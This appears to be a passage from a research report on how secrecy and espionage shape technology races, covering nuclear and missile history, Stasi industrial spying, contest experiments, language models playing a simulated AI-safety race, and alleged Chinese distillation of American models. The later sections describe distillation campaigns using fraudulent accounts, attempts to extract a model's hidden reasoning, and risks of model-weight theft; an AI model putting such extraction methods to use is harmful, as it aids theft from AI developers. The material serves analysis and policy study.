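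The main obstacle was that the two governments disagreed about what each should get in return for restraint. They also bargained over information that would have helped both. Secrecy mattered less, because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide.

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme to avoid sanctions and foreign intervention. It began research on nuclear explosives in 1971 and had built six bombs by the time it abandoned the programme around 1990. The programme was partly exposed in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and international pressure made South Africa give up the planned test. The South African government also had a plan to reveal the bombs if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. It would first tell Western governments in private and then, if that brought no help, carry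 out a test. It never needed to do either, and announced the programme only in 1993, after dismantling it.

Nobody raced against South Africa. The secrecy may have helped, but its neighbours had little ability to build a bomb whatever they knew.

### Testing the two-by-two table

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate their model of how knowledge affects risk. Their table shows how much risk the trailing state takes, depending on what the rivals know and how far it is behind a capable leader.

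| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Low: South African nuclear programme | High: missile race |
| Public knowledge | High: space race | Low: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly class South Africa as close behind the leader, even though it was decades behind the superpowers and well ahead of its neighbours. They write that its rivals "did not know how behind they were", which implies that South Africa was itself the leader. They also call its first weapon, assembled in 1979, thermonuclear, which would make it a hydrogen bomb, but all six of South Africa's weapons were simple uranium bombs of the kind used at Hiroshima. A small state building such weapons in secret tells us little about how a close competitor behaves when it can't see the leader's progress.

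The missile race fits the table only if we go by what the Americans believed. They thought they were far behind when they were ahead, so the "laggard" whose risk the table describes was really the leader. The race also doesn't fit the model's case of private knowledge, in which states can't see each other's capabilities but correctly know the range they might fall in, and nobody sends false messages. Khrushchev was bluffing and the US Air Force was making its own mistakes, so the race is better evidence about deception than about private knowledge.

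Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had backed up their claims, but the Soviets couldn't have done so because the claims were false. The paper's conclusion offers a more plausible version, that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. But disclosure would have revealed Soviet weakness, and Khrushchev had good reason to fear what a stronger rival would do with that knowledge. The case also involves a build-up in the number of missiles, the kind of competition that the paper says its model doesn't cover.

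The treaty is the hardest case to judge. Most countries without nuclear weapons have never tried to build them. A visible gap between them and the nuclear powers may be one reason, but so are alliances, sanctions and the lack of any need for a bomb. Most nuclear powers reveal the size of their stockpiles, which the paper takes as evidence that states accept openness in exchange for peaceful technology. But the states that received this technology in return for agreeing not to build the bomb had no stockpiles to reveal. In the model, a distant laggard is careful only if enmity is low, and the paper treats North Korea as a case where enmity was too high.

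Argentina and Brazil, which the paper mentions as states that could have built a bomb and didn't, may even be a counterexample. Both ran secret nuclear programmes and were roughly level with each other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. According to the table, openness between rivals this close should have increased the risk. But enmity between the two had fallen by then, and both had new civilian governments, so their openness may have been more a result of better relations than a cause.

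That leaves the space race, where the gap was small, the demonstration was public and the country that was behind hurried, but the danger was mostly to rockets and their crews. The paper acknowledges that overall risk was probably lower there. It cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a sign that such races are still dangerous, but *Challenger* broke up in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

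Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, not as a test. A much better test would be hard to build from history, because there have been few races for a radically new weapon and the same two superpowers took part in most of them. A writer who knows how each race ended can usually fit it to a theory. Programmes that stayed hidden for good are missing from the record, as are races that never started because a state misjudged or ignored its rival, so we can't count how often concealment works. None of the races ended in the kind of disaster that the model is about, so we can learn something about speed from the record but very little about disaster.

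These technologies also differ from AI in what rivals can detect and what they can gain by theft. A government could find out that a rival had the bomb by waiting for a test and looking for fallout. AI has no single test of this kind, and a lead in it may consist of many small improvements. Model weights are ready to use, so stealing them could save a rival more time than the stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union.

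### What East Germany gained by stealing

There is more data on industrial espionage than on races between states, of which there have been only a handful. Between 1970 and 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, ran a large network of informants in Western companies, mostly in West Germany. Western governments had restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist countries, and East Germany relied on spying to keep up.

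Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017) measures the economic effect of industrial spying using a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The database records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, with the date, source and keywords for each piece. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most prolific, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344.

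The economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. Over 100,000 items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. The economists then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed over the next three years in industries where the Stasi had just received more information relative to the industry's size. Productivity here means how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They accounted for permanent differences between industries, changes that affected all industries at once, the size of the existing gap, and each country's own research, roughly measured by patent applications.

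In the published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) found that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information, a fairly large difference in this data, reduced the productivity gap between West and East Germany by 7.3 percentage points. They estimate that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The 2017 figures imply that East German industry was still only about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, after two decades of successful theft. On those figures, it would have been about 30 percent as productive without the spying.

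The Stasi may have sent more spies to industries that were going to catch up or fall behind anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out in two ways. They predicted the flow of information from where informants were working in 1970, before the Stasi could have known how each industry would develop. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison, though the differences could be due to chance.

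As a further check, they tested whether East German spying predicted the growth of 18 other developed countries relative to West Germany. In nearly every case it didn't, as expected, because East Germany didn't share the information with those countries.

The size of the overall benefit is less certain than its existence. The 2017 version implied that relative productivity would have been only about 6 percent lower without spying, less than half the published figure. Comparing a planned economy with a market economy is also difficult, and the sample of 16 industries is small. But the main result held after many changes to the method, including leaving out the computer industry.

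Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi's evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of the items they graded as very valuable, and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, probably because its engineers there could understand and use what they received. This would explain why Soviet spying so often led to technical dead ends, as The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes.

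West German productivity growth and patenting were no lower in the industries that the Stasi spied on most. West German firms mostly didn't know about the informants and hardly competed with East German firms, which may explain the apparent conflict with the model by Chen and colleagues, in which a firm that suspects spying does less research. In a race for a single prize, rivals could be more aware of spying and compete more directly.

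East Germany's own research does seem to have suffered. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer East German patent applications per million euros of output over the following three years, a drop equal to about half the average rate. This estimate is less secure than the one for productivity, and patents are an imperfect measure of research, especially in a country where the state could tell firms to copy a foreign design. But it agrees with the work of the historian Kristie Macrakis, who concluded from Stasi files that East Germany put more and more resources into stealing technology and that its own innovation declined.

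Theft was still profitable in the short run. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that in 1988 the benefits to East Germany were worth about 7.3 billion West German marks, while the foreign intelligence service reported an annual operating budget of about 31 million East and West German marks combined. They warn that the cost figures are unreliable, and the budget can't have included the research that East Germany gave up.

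East Germany's computer industry shows the limits of relying on theft. Its engineers had copied a leading IBM computer by 1970, but West German firms still went from being 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in 2017 that without spying the figure would have been 6.6. In 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered the technology in 1988. But Macrakis thinks spying had reached its limits by then, because making advanced chips required so much more of a country. In a news report reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson describes espionage as a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

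## Experiments and simulated races

Each historical race happened only once, but an experimenter can run the same race hundreds of times and change only what the rivals can see. A good test for AI would ask people to choose between safety and speed, and show only some of them their rival's progress. Existing experiments each seem to cover only part of this. Laboratory contests have varied what rivals see without offering a choice about safety. Two recent AI-race experiments offer that choice, but they show every participant everything.

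### Contests with hidden and visible progress

In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare had pairs of people race to solve two puzzles. In each puzzle, a player had to find a set of items that fitted under a weight limit and was worth at least a target amount. The first to solve both puzzles won the prize, and the other got nothing. Players could also quit at any time and take an outside option, which stands for whatever else a competitor could be doing.

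The second puzzle always had a solution, but the first might not. Depending on the version, there was a 0, 20 or 40 percent chance that it was impossible, so a player who was stuck couldn't tell whether to keep trying. The experiment compared three rules:

- Under Daylight, players learned immediately when their rival solved the first puzzle.
- Under Darkness, they learned nothing about their rival until someone had won.
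- Under the Silent Period, they learned at a time announced in advance whether their rival had solved it.

When the first puzzle was certain to be solvable, players tended to quit on learning that they were behind, while those who learned nothing kept going. Doubt about whether the puzzle could be solved led to more quitting, mostly under Darkness. When doubt was high, Daylight made it more likely that somebody would solve the first puzzle, and Darkness made it more likely that both players would reach the second. A well-timed Silent Period had both effects, because players stayed in the race to wait for the news.

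Mostagir and colleagues found no evidence that news of a rival's success encouraged the player who was behind, even though it also showed that the puzzle could be solved. The history of fission seems different, since news of a possible chain reaction drew governments into the race. But those governments had hardly started, while a player who was one puzzle behind had lost half the race. The players also had no reason to fear what a victorious rival would do to them.

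Contest organisers want as many people as possible to keep trying, but someone worried about a dangerous race might prefer the laggard to quit so that the leader could take its time. That person would then rank the three rules differently. An agreement between states to exchange information only at fixed dates, as in the Silent Period, might keep both racing until the next exchange.

People who are behind in a competition don't always give up. Mostagir and colleagues cite a study by Fershtman and Gneezy (2011) in which high-school runners were more likely to quit if they could follow their opponents' performance during the race. But they also cite an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues (2009) in which people competed at adding numbers and those who were behind kept competing.

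### Seeing a rival fail

In a race towards something that may be impossible, a rival's failures are informative too. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) studied this with 56 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Alaska Anchorage. To attempt an innovation, a player drew a poker chip from a bag. A green chip was worth $40, and a player who chose not to draw received $6. There was a 20 percent chance that the bag held only black chips, which made the innovation impossible. Otherwise, it also held green chips, in a proportion the players knew.

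Two players each made an attempt and could try again if they failed. In some contests they knew only their own result, and in others they also knew their rival's. Either the first to succeed took the whole prize, or everyone who succeeded shared it.

When either three-quarters of the chips are green or none are, a player who draws a black chip should lower their estimate of the chance that success is possible from 80 to 50 percent. If they know that their rival has failed too, the estimate should fall to 20 percent. The participants' choices were consistent with this reasoning. In winner-takes-all contests, second attempts were 43 percentage points less common among players who knew that their rival had failed than among players who knew only their own result. When the prize was shared, the difference was 48 points. The difference was much smaller when either half the chips were green or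 none were, because a failure is then weaker evidence.

In the contests with a shared prize and the greener bag, players were 59 percentage points more likely to try again if their rival had succeeded than if it had failed. A demonstration's effect on a laggard may therefore depend on whether second place is worth anything. A state that mainly wants the economic benefits of AI can still get many of them by following the leader, but one that expects the winner to dominate it has less reason to settle for second place.

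The finding about failures also suggests that a state could slow its rival by publishing its own failures, if the rival believed it. However, the bag in the experiment was the same for both players, whereas one laboratory may fail with a method that would work for another. All the participants completed the private contests before the public ones, so practice may explain part of the difference. They could change their earlier answers, which reduces this problem.

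### Leaders and followers in visible races

Some patent-race experiments let players see each other's positions throughout. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players put in the most effort when tied, less when ahead and the least when behind. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found weaker support for the theory that a visible gap ends a race. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

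In the newer experiment, knowledge can also spill over between players, and they invested more when it had done so in the previous round. In the eavesdropping model by Chen and colleagues, however, the prospect of a leak discourages research. Both results may hold, because knowledge gained from a rival can make a player's own research more productive even if the fear of losing knowledge makes research less attractive.

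In all these contests, the experimenter decided what players would learn about each other. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) predicts that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and research is costly. An experiment could test this by letting players choose what to reveal. In a similar experiment by Ederer and Fehr (2007), which Mostagir and colleagues describe, the organiser of a tournament, rather than the contestants, chose what to tell the contestants about their performance. Organisers were reluctant to lie, so their reports were informative, but the contestants still discounted them. Rival states have less reason than an organiser to be honest, and would probably discount each other's reports more.

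### When people choose between safety and speed

These contests measure effort, but a competitor who falls behind in an AI race can also respond by taking less care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han gave people that choice. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants received £2 and a bonus of up to £5.

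Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. After round five, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

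Choosing unsafe development increased the risk of a setback, in which the winner would lose everything it had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Unsafe development could still be tempting. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group against a rival that is always safe, a player that is also always safe ties and earns 59 points. A player that chooses unsafe development in a single round wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and earns 99 points on average.

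The rules are less realistic when the rival is always unsafe. A player who is also always unsafe earns 6.8 points on average, because both companies face a 90 percent risk of a setback. Deliberately losing by choosing safe development once earns 16.6, because losers never suffer a setback. Few governments would consider second place in an AI race safe. The setback also harms only the company that causes it, while the disaster in the race models harms everybody.

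From the second round onwards, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to gambling would predict their choices, but the data did not support either prediction.

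The 10 percent group, which was added later, had a higher rate of unsafe choices. This result is hard to interpret because 69 percent of the group's members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

The findings about how participants responded to their rivals are exploratory, because the researchers hadn't registered them as predictions before the experiment. Participants could see their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. When the two were about level and the participant had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.9 times as high if the rival's last choice was unsafe than if it was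 safe. An analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless throughout reduces this ratio to 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairing two people who were both inclined to take risks.

The effect of position is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The table uses the published regression coefficients to estimate the choices of a participant who would be equally likely to choose safe or unsafe development if the companies were level in the race.

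| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing unsafe when one step ahead | Chance when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 43% | 57% |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | 48% | 52% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | 54% | 46% |
| Both unsafe | 55% | 45% |

Participants who have fallen behind take noticeably more risk only after both companies have been safe. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance when the analysis excludes participants' first-round choices. After their own unsafe choice, participants who are behind take less risk, though the figures for those cases may not differ reliably from 50 percent.

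Another difficulty is that a company can get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than its rival. Players in the lead therefore tend to be more reckless, which could hide any tendency for being ahead to make players more cautious. Giving some participants a head start at random would separate the effect of being ahead from the recklessness of the players who get there.

Every participant could see the same kind of information about their rival, so the experiment can't show what hiding it would do. If participants really do imitate their rivals, seeing a rival's choices would lead them to act more safely when the rival is careful and less safely when the rival is reckless, and most choices in this game were unsafe.

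### When language models play the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play under the same rules. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with the play of the people in the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds one to five |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
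| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but didn't play like a person. The rival's last move best predicted people's choices, while nothing the researchers examined predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. The gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, and the maximum risk best predicted those of two of the Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like people in that its choices depended most on the rival's last move.

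The models' play was also less varied than people's. An algorithm that grouped similar games found 11 patterns, all of which appeared among people. 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of those patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because one model playing 60 times is more like one person playing repeatedly than like 60 different people.

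A short description in the instructions could change how a model responded to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to gamble, it did so 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. A researcher using a model to represent a government would have to choose such a description, and that choice could determine the result.

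It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that wasn't among the seven, 685 test questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game affected the model's choices when P meant safe but not when Q did. Newer models probably understand the game better, but this audit doesn't show that.

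Theory didn't predict how people or the small model, Qwen, behaved. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled how strategies spread when players copy successful ones. At the main settings, 98 percent of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 2 percent are when it is 90 percent. People behaved almost identically at the two levels, and Qwen always chose the safe option at both with the game's usual technology story. Adding a lot of random behaviour can make the theory fit people better.

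Language models could still be useful for testing how information affects a race, because researchers can cheaply repeat the race many times and change what is hidden. The results would be better evidence about AI agents that advise or act for governments than about the governments themselves.

### Games in which teams can spy

Players have more control over information in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, eight to 12 people split into four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either secret from the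 other teams. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

At least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people are already concerned about AI risk.

The facilitators recall theft of model weights or research secrets as one of the most common events across all the games. It mattered most near the end, when the side behind in research was often ahead in hacking and could catch up at once with a successful theft. Sometimes this led to negotiations and sometimes to cyber or military attacks. In other games nobody reacted, and both sides went on to deploy their systems.

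In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In one example, the Chinese teams discover an American company's project, either from published research or by spying, and launch a cyber operation to halt it or steal the result. Katzke and Futerman treat theft and attack as alternatives for the side that is behind, but in this example a single operation could attempt both.

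Openness didn't always calm the race. When all research was public, the companies almost always tried to advance as quickly as possible. But military build-ups seemed less destabilising than the growth of cyber power, and the facilitators suggest this may be because teams could see the build-ups. Openness about research may have failed to calm the race because published research, unlike a visible army, gives rivals know-how as well as showing them where a competitor stands.

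Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

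The design of the game probably encouraged some of this behaviour. Each team has a score for cyber power, which makes hacking an obvious move, and a private question about whether to break a treaty reminds players that they could. Players may also take more risks near the end because the game will be over before they face the consequences. Whether a theft succeeds depends partly on dice, so the number of successful thefts is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a real company's weights.

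The three people who ran the games also helped design them and wrote the paper with one colleague. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They relied partly on memory, because they completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account is therefore more useful for identifying possible moves than for estimating how likely each one is. For example, teams bribed researchers at rival companies, pooled their cyber defences against an expected theft, and signed treaties while continuing the banned research in secret. The facilitators could test how much secrecy contributed to the bad endings by randomly assigning groups to play with or without secret actions.

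## Copying and spying in the US-China race

In the simulated races, the side that was behind often caught up with a single theft. American companies and officials report slower, more mundane copying in the real race. Chinese developers distil American models by training their own on those models' answers. They may also use the American models to write practice tasks for their own models or grade their work.

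American developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

### What American companies and agencies have reported

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made roughly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, made about 1 percent.

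Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. This is good evidence of who made the requests, although Anthropic describes the records without reproducing them. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings, because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

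In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, took up the complaint in a White House memorandum. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He added that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

The US government made its most specific accusations on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies, which handle electronic intelligence, civilian cybersecurity and federal policing, named six companies.

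| Company | Exchanges with Claude counted by Anthropic | What NSA, CISA and FBI allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Distilled American models from late 2024 to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| Alibaba | Not named | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service |
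| StepFun | Not named | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's programming |
| Z.AI | Not named | Distilled billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 |

The agencies say that the Chinese government was likely aware of this and that distillation makes development "significantly shorter", though their summary gives no figure. They also call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it.

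Some details are puzzling. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3 with the same names, but then much of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for others to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on every detail, but they don't refute the main accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic found independently.

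### China's reply

The day after the agencies published their advisory, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". She attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official quoted in Reuters' November 2026 investigation, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

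A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which doesn't speak for the government, makes the case at greater length. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes these points:

- Western researchers also train models on the output of better ones. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna both learned from OpenAI's GPT models. Calling it theft when Chinese companies do it is a double standard.
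- American companies build on Chinese models too. Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company admitted this after developers found the name in the software's responses.
- American developers have themselves used other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors after downloading millions of pirated books.
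- Distillation can't transfer a model's underlying design or its efficiency, and these are areas where Chinese developers have made advances of their own. DeepSeek, for example, developed methods that reduce the cost of processing long texts.

The charge of a double standard is partly justified. Chinese researchers have also described distillation openly in academic papers, which suggests they considered it normal. In one paper that Reuters found, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to produce 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models.

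Composer 2 is a weaker example, because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to build on. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other American products based on Chinese open models, and the same applies to them. These cases show that American companies benefit from Chinese work, but not that an American company has used thousands of false accounts to copy a model that a Chinese company was trying to protect.

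### Whether breaking the terms of use is espionage

Most of a model's answers aren't secret, because the developer sells them to the public, so collecting them is hardly espionage. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which is closer to espionage.

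The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, which doesn't establish that it ordered it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but they don't instruct companies to copy American models.

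One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Companies acting on the ministry's orders would have little reason to ask this. The public evidence therefore suggests that the state tolerates and perhaps welcomes the copying but does not direct it.

The legal status of distillation is unsettled. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and according to Fudan University there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's intellectual property. Breaking the terms of use is normally a dispute between a company and its customer. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, he referred to covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses the line into theft, which implies that some distillation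 doesn't.

Copying narrows the gap between the US and China just as much whether the Chinese state orders it or companies do it on their own. The difference matters more for any attempt to stop the copying. Beijing could cancel a state programme, but to stop companies from distilling American models it would have to police its own industry, which would benefit its main rival.

### The engineer who took Google's files

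The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

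While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, Mint reports in *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In late 2023 Ding also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for recruiting technical talent.

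In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had this intent or knowledge when he took the files. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

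The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria, who called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), a total of five entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

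Courts and governments therefore use different standards. Prosecutors couldn't prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese state, but the State Department could punish the Chinese businesses connected to him. Counting espionage convictions would understate the theft that benefits Chinese companies, and counting official accusations could overstate how much of that theft the Chinese state directs.

The case also shows how much work can remain after a theft. Ding had plans for a computing system but still needed chips, engineers and money to build one. Zhisuan was proposing to develop such a system and seeking investors.

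### Stolen weights and spying in both directions

Neither the distillation campaigns nor the Ding case involved stolen model weights. The weights would be worth far more to a rival, and their theft would be harder to notice. Distillation leaves records with the company that supplies the answers, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model on its own computers without contacting the developer again.

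Chinese companies' public models have generally trailed the best American ones, so they probably aren't stolen frontier models under new names. But a government that had stolen a model's weights might keep them for its own use, for instance in cyber operations, so the quality of public models doesn't rule out theft.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, The Next Web reports in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Protecting the models will be difficult. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND expected it to need much more investment. Strict security also slows a company's own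 researchers, who need access to the weights for their work.

The allegation that attracted the most attention in late 2026 involved Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November after an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The spying allegation is unproven. Beijing denies it, the Justice Department had reached no conclusion by mid-November, and American officials disagree about the strength of the evidence, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. President Trump said that Huang had denied to him knowing of any spying.

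The United States also spies on China. The claims about Nvidia come partly from American intelligence on China's Ministry of State Security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, which has since become China's leading designer of AI chips. Less is publicly known about American spying on Chinese AI laboratories, but this is weak evidence that little of it happens, because American agencies publicise Chinese operations to warn companies and have no reason to publicise their own.

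The two countries probably want different things from espionage. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so American spies have less know-how to steal. They would have more use for information about China's position, such as what Chinese companies haven't released, how many chips those companies have and what the government plans to do with the technology.

### How much of the gap copying closes

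The estimates that put Chinese models six and a half to nine months behind American ones already include whatever Chinese developers gained by copying. To measure the effect of copying, we would need to know how large the gap would be without it. If the current gap is six and a half months, copying closes almost half the gap if it would otherwise be 12 months, but less than a fifth if it would otherwise be eight.

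Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap with the US. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none gave a figure for distillation's contribution.

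Each side also has an interest in its answer. If Chinese progress depends on American models, export controls on chips look more effective and American companies look further ahead. Anthropic makes this argument and adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. If Chinese progress instead comes from talent and efficient methods, the controls look less effective and Chinese companies more impressive.

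The size of the lag doesn't show whether Brell is copying Arden. Suppose Brell does no original research and needs six months to collect Arden's answers, train a model and release it. Brell will always be about six months behind what Arden has released, but the lag would be the same if Brell never copied and its own research was six months behind. If Arden stopped releasing new models, a Brell that relied on copying would soon stop improving, while one that did its own research would keep improving.

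Copying can be quick. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was winning American users by early September. If the agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5's output to train K3, the copying took less than three months. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

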